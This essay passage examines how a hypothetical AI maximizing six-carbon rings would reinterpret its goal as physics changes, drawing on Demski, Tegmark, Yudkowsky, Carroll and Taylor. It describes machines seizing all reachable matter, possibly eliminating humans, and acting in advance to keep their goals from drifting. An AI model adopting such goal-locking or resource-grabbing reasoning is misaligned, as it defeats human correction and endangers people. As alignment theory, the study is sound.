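Both proposals treat the old goal as a function of what the world is made of. In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Demski (2020) argues that an agent's preferences needn't take that form. He objects to what he calls reductive utility, in which a possible world is a complete physical configuration of the universe and a computable function gives each world a score. Under reductive utility, a machine whose goal is carbon rings in a universe of quarks needs a utility function that can identify which arrangements of quarks are the rings. If the machine's physical theory changes, someone has to write a new way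 to identify them.

Demski prefers a theory developed by Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, in which an agent assigns probabilities and values to events. An event is anything the agent can think about, such as "there is a ring in this flask". It doesn't have to be a set of complete worlds, and there may be no complete worlds, because any description can be made more detailed. Tables and chairs have the same standing as quarks, since the agent infers all of them from experience.

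The main constraint is that values average correctly. If *A* and *B* can't both happen, then

*U*(*A* or *B*) = [*P*(*A*) × *U*(*A*) + *P*(*B*) × *U*(*B*)] / [*P*(*A*) + *P*(*B*)]

Suppose the machine values a ring in the flask at 1. It then learns that the quarks in such a ring could be in either of two arrangements, the first with a probability of 90 per cent. It can value both arrangements at 1, or it can value the first at 1.1 and the second at 0.1, which also gives an expected value of 0.9 × 1.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 1. Both choices match its earlier valuation, and the theory doesn't determine which one the machine should use.

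Demski's approach removes the need for a lowest level but doesn't make the translation unique. A reviewer on LessWrong agreed that the problem of changing ontologies is real but thought his essay only hinted at a solution. A full answer would have to specify the language in which the agent describes events and how observations change the value it gives them. The reviewer preferred infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory that keeps utility functions but has its own limitations.

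Doing without a lowest level would be an advantage if physics doesn't have one. *Reductionism, Emergence, and Effective Field Theories* (Castellani, 2000) describes the view that physicists will at most find a never-ending tower of theories, each with its own basic objects and laws. If so, an agent that put off defining its goal until it knew the final physics would never define it.

### Carbon with extra neutrons

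To see how much these difficulties matter, take a squiggle that is a ring of six carbon atoms. Suppose a machine wants as many separate rings as possible and begins with a model in which atoms are basic. (The rings have to be separate. If they could share atoms, the machine would do better to make diamond, where every atom belongs to twelve six-atom rings.)

The machine first discovers that atoms have nuclei. Every carbon nucleus has six protons, but carbon-12 has six neutrons, carbon-13 has seven and carbon-14 has eight. About 99 per cent of natural carbon is carbon-12 and nearly all the rest is carbon-13. Only about one atom in a trillion is carbon-14, which is radioactive. The old model had one category, carbon, for all three, so the machine has to decide whether a ring that contains carbon-14 counts towards its goal.

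The machine could accept as carbon any nucleus with six protons, only the stable ones, or only carbon-12. Each rule is complete, but the carbon-12 rule isn't quite faithful, because it rejects the rings that contain carbon-13, about 6 per cent of those the machine used to count. The other two rules disagree only about carbon-14, which occurs in roughly six natural rings in a trillion. Both are faithful for practical purposes, so the translation isn't unique.

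The choice among the three rules hardly affects what the machine does, except with the 1 per cent of carbon that is carbon-13. Half of any carbon-14 turns into nitrogen in about 5,700 years, which spoils the rings, so a machine whose goal is lasting rings has a reason to avoid it under every rule. If the machine can build nuclei, it can make more rings from the same protons and neutrons by using carbon-12, since each ring takes 72 of them instead of the 84 needed with carbon-14.

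This works out well because the doubtful atoms are rare and no better than ordinary ones. Suppose instead that the machine discovered that dark matter, the unseen material that outweighs ordinary matter about five to one, has its own chemistry, including something like carbon that forms rings. Nobody has evidence for this, but if it were true, whether "dark carbon" counts as carbon would determine what happens to most of the matter within the machine's reach.

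### A ring without a definite shape

The machine next learns quantum mechanics, in which nuclei don't have exact positions. *Electrons as an environment for nuclei within molecules* (2020) notes that a molecule with fixed distances and angles conflicts with the uncertainty principle. According to *Is Chemistry Really Founded in Quantum Mechanics?* (2020), the basic equation includes only the electrons and nuclei in a given chemical formula and the electrical forces between them, so it doesn't specify rings either. Benzene, which is a ring, and 1,5-hexadiyne, which is a chain, both have six carbon and six hydrogen atoms, so the equation is the same for both.

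Chemists usually recover a molecule's shape by first treating its nuclei as clamped in place, a step in the Born-Oppenheimer approximation. In 2018, *Pre-Born-Oppenheimer Molecular Structure Theory* reported that nobody had a rigorous and practical definition of molecular structure without that approximation. *Emergence* (2025) describes progress since then by Lang and colleagues, who treated nuclei and electrons alike and still found the triangular shape that experiments show for one molecule. The same review explains that shapes are usually clear in practice because nuclei are far heavier than electrons and jitter over distances much smaller than the gaps between nuclei.

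The machine can now count rings by averaging, so a molecule with a 90 per cent chance of being found as a ring adds 0.9 to the total. This rule is complete once the machine has fixed how close two nuclei must be to count as bonded. It is also faithful, because the molecules the machine counted before have probabilities very near 0 or 1. But the machine could instead give a full point to any molecule whose probability is above one half, and that rule fits the familiar cases just as well.

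The two rules can lead to different plans. Suppose the machine has enough resources for either 100 certain rings or 125 doubtful molecules, each 60 per cent likely to be found as a ring. The averaging rule scores the certain rings at 100 and the doubtful molecules at 75. The cut-off rule scores the doubtful molecules higher, at 125 to 100. This difference would matter only if doubtful molecules took fewer resources to make and keep than certain rings, and ordinary chemistry gives no reason to expect that.

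Averaging is also the more natural choice for this machine, because an expected-utility maximizer already weights each outcome by its probability. A machine that adds up rings can therefore treat quantum probabilities like any other uncertainty, in which case its plans stay the same.

### Who counts the atoms

In quantum field theory, particles are excitations of fields that fill all of space, and the number of particles can depend on who is counting. According to *The Unruh effect and its applications* (2007), an observer with constant acceleration finds a warm bath of particles where an unaccelerated one finds none. The temperature of the bath is

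*T* = *ħa* / (2π*ck*)

where *a* is the acceleration, *c* the speed of light, *ħ* the reduced Planck constant and *k* Boltzmann's constant. "As many rings as possible" is therefore incomplete until the machine has said which observer's count it means. It could use an unaccelerated observer's count or its own. Both agree with everything it counted before, so again the translation isn't unique.

The disagreement is tiny. Schützhold (2010), in *Fundamental Quantum Effects from a Quantum-Optics Perspective*, gives a temperature of about 4 × 10⁻²⁰ kelvin for an acceleration equal to gravity at the Earth's surface. An observer would need an acceleration of about 2.5 × 10²⁰ metres per second squared to reach even one kelvin (*Decoherence as detector of the Unruh effect, II*, 2025), and no machine made of atoms could withstand that.

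The effect is even smaller for carbon. *Quest for a 'direct' observation of the Unruh effect with classical electrodynamics* (2018) explains that massless particles, such as photons, are the ones worth looking for in such a bath. The rest energy of one carbon atom is about 3 × 10³³ times the typical thermal energy at 4 × 10⁻²⁰ kelvin. The chance of finding such an atom in the bath falls exponentially with that ratio, and rings would be rarer still. The machine can pick either observer and continue as before.

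### Why chemistry survives new physics

These discoveries have already happened. Physicists also have a general reason to think that future ones will not change our account of ordinary molecules. Carroll (2021), in *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes*, argues that we already know the laws underlying everyday life at one level of description. These laws, which he calls the Core Theory, are the Standard Model of particle physics together with general relativity where gravity is weak.

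Carroll relies on effective field theory, a method for describing events below a cut-off energy without knowing what happens above it. Unknown high-energy physics still has some influence, but most of it is absorbed into quantities already measured, such as masses and the strengths of forces. The rest shrinks as the energy of the process falls further below the cut-off. *Cambridge Lectures on The Standard Model* (2024) gives the example of a cup of tea, which we can describe without quantum gravity. Physicists have tested the Core Theory in particle collisions up to about 10¹¹ electronvolts, almost thirty billion times the 3.6 electronvolt energy of the bond between two carbon atoms.

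New particles could still exist, but Carroll argues that any that mattered to everyday objects would have shown up in accelerators, unless they are very short-lived or very rare. Neutrinos interact so weakly that about 10²¹ of them pass through a person in a lifetime and roughly one interacts with an atom in the body. A particle that noticeably altered a carbon ring would have to interact far more strongly.

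He doesn't claim to have proved this, and he leaves out the early universe, the surroundings of black holes and neutron stars, dark matter and dark energy. The argument assumes that nature looks like a quantum field theory at low energies. In *What is Quantum Field Theory, and What Did We Think It Is?*, Steven Weinberg thinks any quantum theory will very likely look this way if it respects relativity at large distances and widely separated experiments don't affect each other, though he allows that the deepest theory may be something else. *Spacetime emergence* (2024) warns, however, that physicists often talk about low-energy regimes without an underlying theory to justify it.

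Even with these doubts, the argument gives good reason to think that a faithful translation of the ring will remain available, because any later theory has to reproduce the chemistry of carbon. The exceptions matter less because a ring can't survive in most of them. Carbon bonds break at energies far below those at which the Core Theory is untested. This reasoning would not apply to a squiggle defined by some feature of space-time itself.

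The argument does not show that the machine will choose the faithful translation. Even in a world with stable chemistry, a machine like AIXI-atomic could count only the atoms in an imaginary world.

New physics might also change the machine's plans but not its goal, for example by providing a better source of energy. Carroll is sceptical about this too. He thinks the last new particle or force that anyone put to technological use was arguably the pion, discovered in 1947.

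### When there are infinitely many rings

Carroll's argument doesn't cover the size of the universe. Suppose the machine concludes that space goes on forever and contains matter everywhere. Six-carbon rings already form without its help, so there are infinitely many of them, and making another 10⁴⁰ doesn't change that. Counting rings now gives every action the same infinite score, so the machine needs a new rule to rank its actions. Its choice of rule can completely change its plans.

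Suppose the machine can either make 10⁴⁰ rings for certain or take a gamble with an even chance of making 10⁴³ rings or none. If it used a plain count in a finite universe, it would take the gamble. The table shows four rules it might use in an infinite universe. The last is a bounded score, *n*/(*n* + 10⁴⁰), where *n* is the number of rings the machine adds.

| Rule | Certain 10⁴⁰ rings | Gamble on 10⁴³ rings | Choice |
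|---|---|---|---|
| Count all rings everywhere | Infinite | Infinite | None |
| Count the rings the machine adds | 10⁴⁰ | 5 × 10⁴² | Gamble |
| Change in average rings per cubic metre of all space | 0 | 0 | None |
| Bounded score for rings added | 0.5 | 0.4995 | Certain rings |

The second and third rules both rank certain outcomes as the old count did in a finite universe. In an infinite universe, a machine with the second rule takes over whatever it can reach, while a machine with the third has no reason to make any rings, because nothing it does within a finite region changes the average. The bounded rule also ranks more rings above fewer, but it makes the machine much more cautious.

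The machine's expected number of rings can be infinite even if it believes that the universe is finite, as long as it doesn't know how large. This happens if it considers ever larger universes and the number of rings it could make grows as fast as the probabilities shrink, as in the coin-tossing game with squiggles as prizes. *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007) proves that if an agent considers all computable hypotheses and has a computable utility function, its expected utilities converge to finite values only if the function is bounded.

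In *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009), de Blanc extends the result to agents that act over time and says that a bounded utility function may be the simplest remedy. His theorem covers goals that depend only on what the agent perceives, so it does not apply to a goal about rings in the outside world, though he suspects that the argument could cover some other goals. Adopting a bounded utility function would change the machine's attitude to risk, and the old count of rings gave it no reason to make that change.

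A goal can also be complete, faithful and unique without determining what the machine should do. Wyeth and Hutter give an example in which an agent should take a certain action eventually, but always does better by taking it one step later. Suppose a machine can double its stock of carbon every century, forever, as long as it doesn't turn any into rings. Converting everything after *n* centuries gives 2ⁿ times as many rings as converting it now, so waiting another century always looks better, but a machine that always waits makes no rings. There is no best plan, even though every possible history has a definite score. This problem doesn't arise if the machine can reach only a finite amount of matter, because the doubling has to stop.

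Demski discusses a similar case, in which an agent earns points for pressing a button at any time and loses points if it never does. He wants to allow such preferences, which reductive utility rules out because no program can check an endless future for a button press. His agent would estimate the chance that it will ever press the button and revise the estimate as time passes. But Demski concedes that, when delay brings a real benefit, such an agent might delay forever while still believing that it will eventually press the button. A squiggle maximizer with this fault might never make a squiggle, but it would still take all the carbon it could get.

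## Whether new physics pushes the goal toward something less arbitrary

When several readings of an old goal fit the new physics, the machine has to act on one of them. If after every discovery it tends to pick the reading that is simplest in its new theory, its goal might drift from one particular molecule toward something less arbitrary. A ring of six carbon atoms is arbitrary because the same training could just as easily have produced a ring of five. Computing power is less arbitrary, since almost any mind has a use for it, but that doesn't necessarily make it a better goal for people.

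### Tegmark's argument

In *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2014) sees a conflict between two things that would help an AI achieve its goals, keeping those goals and building a better model of the world. The better model may reveal the old goals to be "misguided, meaningless or even undefined". His example is an AI programmed to maximize the number of people whose souls go to heaven. It begins by making people more compassionate and getting more of them to church. Then it reaches a complete scientific understanding of human consciousness and discovers that there are no souls. Tegmark suspects that the same could happen to any goal based on our present understanding, such as making human life as meaningful as possible.

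Tegmark says that, leaving quantum effects aside, a well-defined goal would specify how all the particles in the universe should be arranged at the end of time. But physics may not have an end of time, and an arrangement the AI achieves earlier will typically not last. Programmers could instead try to score every possible arrangement for goodness. There are more than a googolplex (a 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros) of them, and most contain no stars, planets or people, so nobody has any experience to judge them by. He traces words like "good" and "happy" to preferences that evolution gave us, and sees no guarantee that a superintelligence could define them rigorously.

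He lists some quantities that do seem definable:

- the share of all matter that is in the form of one organism, such as humans or the bacterium *E. coli*;
- the computing capacity of the universe;
- the AI's ability to predict the future;
- "causal entropy", a stand-in for how many future opportunities remain open;
- the amount of consciousness, if it corresponds to a measurable property of information, as the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi has argued.

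Tegmark concludes that, of the goals anyone can currently program, only those expressed in purely physical terms are guaranteed to stay well defined as an AI becomes more intelligent. He sees no reason to think any of them would keep humanity alive. In his view, humans are a historical accident and not the best solution to any physics problem, so an AI with a rigorous goal could achieve it better by eliminating us.

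Squiggles are arrangements of particles, so by this argument they are among the most durable goals an AI could have. The first item on Tegmark's list is almost a squiggle goal, with a bacterium as the squiggle. If training left an AI with a mixture of goals, and the AI dropped each one it found to be undefined, it would lose interest in souls and perhaps in meaning, but it would keep the squiggles. Ngo's argument also predicts goals of this kind, but it relies on a pressure toward simplicity, while this one only requires that squiggle goals remain after the AI drops others.

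### Physical terms that didn't last

A goal stated in physical terms is not guaranteed to stay well defined as physics changes. "Atom" comes from the Greek for "uncuttable", and atoms were once thought to be fundamental. Arbital describes how definitions have since moved from atoms to protons to quarks, which may themselves be made of unknown particles. Caloric turned out not to exist, so an AI built to collect it would have ended up in the same position as the one that wanted souls in heaven.

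Even entropy, which Tegmark includes among the safe quantities, depends on what an agent can tell apart. In 1900 chemists knew about neon, but not that it consists mainly of two isotopes, neon-20 and neon-22. They would have seen no change in entropy if someone had mixed equal amounts of the two at the same temperature and pressure, because as far as they knew it was neon mixing with neon. A physicist who distinguishes the isotopes counts an increase of

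Δ*S* = *Nk* ln 2

where *N* is the total number of atoms and *k* is Boltzmann's constant. An entropy maximizer that discovered isotopes would suddenly have a new way to raise its score.

Yudkowsky replied to Tegmark by email in September 2014 and drew almost the opposite lesson. He thought defining a goal over exact physical states would be a mistake, because the AI would have an ontological crisis if the Standard Model were even slightly wrong. He expected designers to attach goals to higher-level concepts known to be imperfect, along with a method for moving them to a new theory. He pointed out that people kept their intuitive grasp of what it means to be happy after discovering that brains are made of neurons.

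A concept seems to survive changes in physics if later theories still have to account for what it described, even if it didn't name anything fundamental. The concept of heat survived the rejection of caloric theory because hot water still melts ice. Carbon rings should survive for the same reason, since physicists have thoroughly tested the laws behind chemistry. Happiness may survive too, so squiggles are clearly a more durable goal than souls, but perhaps no more durable than many ordinary human concerns.

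Tegmark accepted in a later online discussion that de Blanc's corridor example arguably has a clear best answer, but he doubted that anything deserves to be called a solution when a discovery destroys the whole worldview in which a goal made sense. *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (2019) examines Tegmark's argument as one of four possible weaknesses in the theory behind orthogonality and instrumental convergence. It concludes that the criticisms justify some caution but are far from conclusive.

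### Taylor's obliqueness thesis

Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, made a more general case for drift in 2024. Her obliqueness thesis says that some parts of an agent change as it gets smarter but don't converge, so the agent doesn't divide neatly into values that stay the same and beliefs that converge on the truth. This puts her between two views she rejects. The strong form of the orthogonality thesis says that an intelligent agent can have any goal, with no difficulty beyond computing how to achieve it. The opposite view, which she calls diagonality, says that final goals converge to a single point as intelligence increases.

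One of her reasons is that an agent states its goals in terms of what it thinks exists, and intelligent agents revise their view of what exists. She suggests that paperclips make most sense as a goal for minds of around human intelligence, because simpler minds don't have the concept and much more capable ones would find it an unnatural way to divide up the world.

Ideally, a new theory would agree with the old one and only add detail, like adding furniture to a map of a house. Taylor thinks new physics is more like discovering that the house has extra rooms and that its doors lead to different places, so the old map must be stretched to fit. An agent could choose the translation of its goal that needs the least stretching, which is roughly what de Blanc's method does. But Taylor objects that choosing how to measure the stretching is more like having a preference than following a rule of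 reason. This seems right, since different measures can favour different translations and the old goal doesn't determine which measure to use.

Taylor also argues that beliefs and values are hard to separate. Suppose two theories of physics are possible, A and B, and two agents weigh them differently:

| | Probability of A | Value of a ring if A is true | Probability of B | Value of a ring if B is true |
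|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Second agent | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1 |

Multiplying probability by value gives 1/2 under each theory for the first agent and 1/3 under each for the second. Both agents therefore give the theories equal weight in every decision about rings, so they always make the same choices. Nobody expects an agent's beliefs to be independent of its intelligence. If nothing in the agent's behaviour distinguishes its beliefs from its values, Taylor doubts that its values are independent of its intelligence either. She considers this one of her weaker arguments. An agent that stores its goal separately can keep it fixed even if observers can't tell which part is the goal. But a trained network may not store its goal separately, so the argument applies more strongly to an accidental goal than to one that programmers wrote down.

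She thinks intelligent agents also tend to notice symmetries and adjust their values to fit. For example, people who reflect on personal identity may stop caring whether they keep the same atoms, because physics doesn't distinguish identical configurations. A machine that wanted a left-handed molecule might decide that its mirror image was just as good. That would make its goal slightly less arbitrary, although a machine that kept making only left-handed molecules would not be contradicting itself.

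Taylor roughly guesses that intelligence and values are 3 degrees apart, where 90 degrees would mean independence, though she admits that it's unclear what the number measures. One reader guessed 60 degrees, and thought that agents of any intelligence could still have any coherent goal stated in an ontology that closely matches reality. A squiggle defined by its chemistry meets that condition better than a paperclip, whose definition depends on human offices. Another reader thought the lack of a satisfactory translation method so far was very weak evidence that none exists.

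### Computers instead of squiggles

The reader who told Ngo that advanced agents would care about abstract computations was extending an idea from functional decision theory. In that theory, an agent decides as if it were choosing its algorithm's output everywhere the algorithm runs. The reader also applied this idea to goals, and so predicted that such an agent would fill space with computronium (matter arranged to compute as efficiently as possible) instead of squiggles.

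New physics would be less likely to undermine a goal about algorithms or mathematical structures than anything on Tegmark's list. Seven is prime whether the world consists of atoms, quarks or something else. If an AI with a mixture of goals loses the ones that physical discoveries undermine, its mathematical goals should be among the last it loses.

But how an agent makes decisions doesn't determine what it wants. Someone could become convinced that they are a pattern of information and still want to live by the sea. Similarly, a machine could decide on behalf of all its copies at once and still have them all make squiggles. The prediction is plausible mainly for a machine that already has some goals about computation, and even then its squiggle goal would have to fade.

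A LessWrong writer influenced by the philosopher Nick Land expects competition to push goals toward something less arbitrary. On this view, a paperclip maximizer has to keep translating between its latest physics and the human concept of a paperclip. This extra work disadvantages it against rivals that pursue intelligence for its own sake, and they eventually outgrow it.

The size of the disadvantage matters a lot. Suppose translating the chemical definition of its goal slows a squiggle maximizer's growth by one part in a million. A rival that doubles its resources 200 times could grow from one gram to more than the mass of the observable universe. In the same period, the squiggle maximizer doubles 199.9998 times and ends up about 0.014 per cent smaller. The one-in-a-million figure is invented, but the translation shouldn't take much of a superintelligence's effort. The writer also concedes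 that a machine with a stupid goal might only need to win once, if it could then stop rivals from appearing.

### Settling the question in advance

A machine that wants to keep its goal has a reason to prevent drift. By its present standards, a future self that builds computers instead of rings is a failure. It can therefore choose now how to respond to discoveries it hasn't made yet. If *R* is a rule for reinterpreting the goal, the machine can score it by

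*EU*(*R*) = Σ *P*(*d*) × *U*(*o*)

where the sum runs over possible discoveries *d*, and *o* is the outcome if the machine follows *R* after discovering *d*.

Suppose the machine must choose between two rules for setting its goal under a new theory of physics. The first is to adopt whatever goal is simplest in the new theory, which has a 10 per cent chance of leading the machine to make computers and no rings. The second is to keep counting whatever passes today's chemical tests for a ring. If the rules are otherwise equal, the first yields a tenth fewer expected rings, so the machine chooses the second.

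A squiggle maximizer that plans to send probes to other galaxies has a further reason to decide early how to interpret its goal. A message from the Andromeda galaxy takes about 2.5 million years to arrive, so probes that independently made the same discovery might act on different interpretations for a very long time before they could compare them.

Yudkowsky's email to Tegmark suggests that goals are most likely to change before a machine can plan this way. An AI might start as "a big soup of self-modifying heuristics", and the first part to reason well about changes to its own code might take over the rest. He expects the machine's goals to stop changing once it has a coherent utility function and can predict precisely how self-modification will affect it. If he is right, the physics in an AI's training data could shape its goal much more than anything it discovers later.

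Tegmark had also suggested that an AI might reject its goal after learning where the goal came from, just as people use contraceptives even though evolution shaped them to reproduce. Yudkowsky answered that human brains never represented maximizing reproduction as a goal, so people who use contraceptives are rejecting what natural selection favoured rather than a goal of their own. A squiggle maximizer that learned about its training would therefore still pursue squiggles.

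### Where the choice has to stop

The formula for scoring rules works only when the machine can describe the possible outcomes in its present terms. If a discovery leads to states that *U* doesn't cover, the machine can't use *U* to decide which reading is best there. It might have a second preference, about how to extend its goal to new cases. But that preference is also stated in terms that new physics could make unclear. The machine would then need a third preference to interpret the second, and so on.

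The old goal can still rule out any reading that gives no points to familiar rings, as long as the machine can still recognize them. The choice among the remaining readings ultimately has to depend on how the machine operates. It may take the first acceptable reading it finds, or it may have a built-in bias toward short descriptions. Such a bias would make the goal less arbitrary, but only within the limits set by the familiar cases. For example, it might lead the machine to ignore differences between isotopes, but not to give up rings for computers.

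Those limits hold if the machine always goes back to its original cases. If it compares each new reading only with the last one, small changes can accumulate. Suppose each revision drops 1 per cent of what counted under the previous reading, and the losses are independent. After 100 revisions, only about 37 per cent (0.99¹⁰⁰) of what originally counted would still count.

A wish to be consistent doesn't settle the matter either, because an agent that drops a value is as consistent as one that carries it over. A confused agent has a reason to resolve its confusion, but consistency gives it no reason to prefer either result. Arbital recommends carrying values over, but considers whether this advice is circular, since it says we "should" rescue our values and "should" is one of the concepts that need rescuing. It accepts the circularity because people who follow the advice end up with a view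 that approves of having followed it. An agent that dropped its goal could also approve of having done so, so for a machine this argument supports both outcomes.

People can ask themselves what they would have valued if they had grown up knowing the truth. Someone who had always known that heat is moving particles would probably still like warm rooms. The nearest equivalent for a squiggle maximizer would be to repeat its training with the new physics included. But if its original goal was an accident, the second run might well produce a different goal that doesn't involve rings.

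### A goal nobody meant

A diamond maximizer's programmers had a substance in mind, so the machine's interpretation of "diamond" can be wrong even if the machine detects no error. When an editor changed the LessWrong definition from three carbon neighbours to four, the change was a correction because people already knew what substance the definition was meant to describe.

Nobody intended the squiggle goal that training produced, so there is no intention to compare a reading of it with, and nothing beyond the machine's own judgements and procedures can make one reading correct. The machine has no more reason to defer to whatever the goal grew out of, such as the counter of reward signals in Yudkowsky's story, than people have to consult natural selection about contraception. Two copies of the machine might search through the possible readings in different orders and settle on different ones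 without either making a mistake.

One commenter on Tegmark's exchange with Yudkowsky concluded that, in such cases, the original "utility function" was never strictly a utility function, because it ranked actions only after someone had chosen an interpretation. That seems accurate when acceptable interpretations lead to different plans. In familiar cases, though, the goal already ranks actions, and a machine can do a lot of damage acting on it before its understanding of physics changes.

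Without an outside standard, new physics does not generally tend to improve the goal or make it more natural. Whether the goal drifts depends on details such as how the machine breaks ties and whether it remembers the original cases. Taylor similarly expects that what an agent counts as a paperclip would depend on both its starting assumptions and its later reflection.

### What this matters to people

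Most of these differences wouldn't affect whether people survive. Whichever isotopes the machine accepts in its six-carbon rings, it still has a use for all the matter it can get. The same is true if its goal drifts toward computing power or intelligence.

Drift could have more effect on whether the result has any value. A universe full of computers might contain minds with lives worth living, depending on what the computers run. A machine that ended up maximizing consciousness might also produce such minds, although Tegmark doubts that maximizing consciousness is enough. He asks whether 10 billion people in unbearable pain could be better than 9 billion happy ones.

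If the goal lapses into indifference, the machine gives every action the same score and has no reason to take anyone's atoms. The averaging rule for an infinite universe leads to this indifference.

A machine can still have reasons to act after a goal loses its meaning. Yudkowsky guessed that an AI that wanted souls in heaven might base most of its actions on the small remaining chance that hidden souls exist. A machine whose formula scores staples and clocks as well as squiggles would also keep making staples and clocks if the squiggle score became a constant.

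A machine that foresaw the lapse would try to prevent it, since an indifferent successor would make fewer squiggles. If the lapse came after the machine had built factories and launched self-reproducing probes, those could keep running on their existing instructions, and the machine would no longer care whether they continued.
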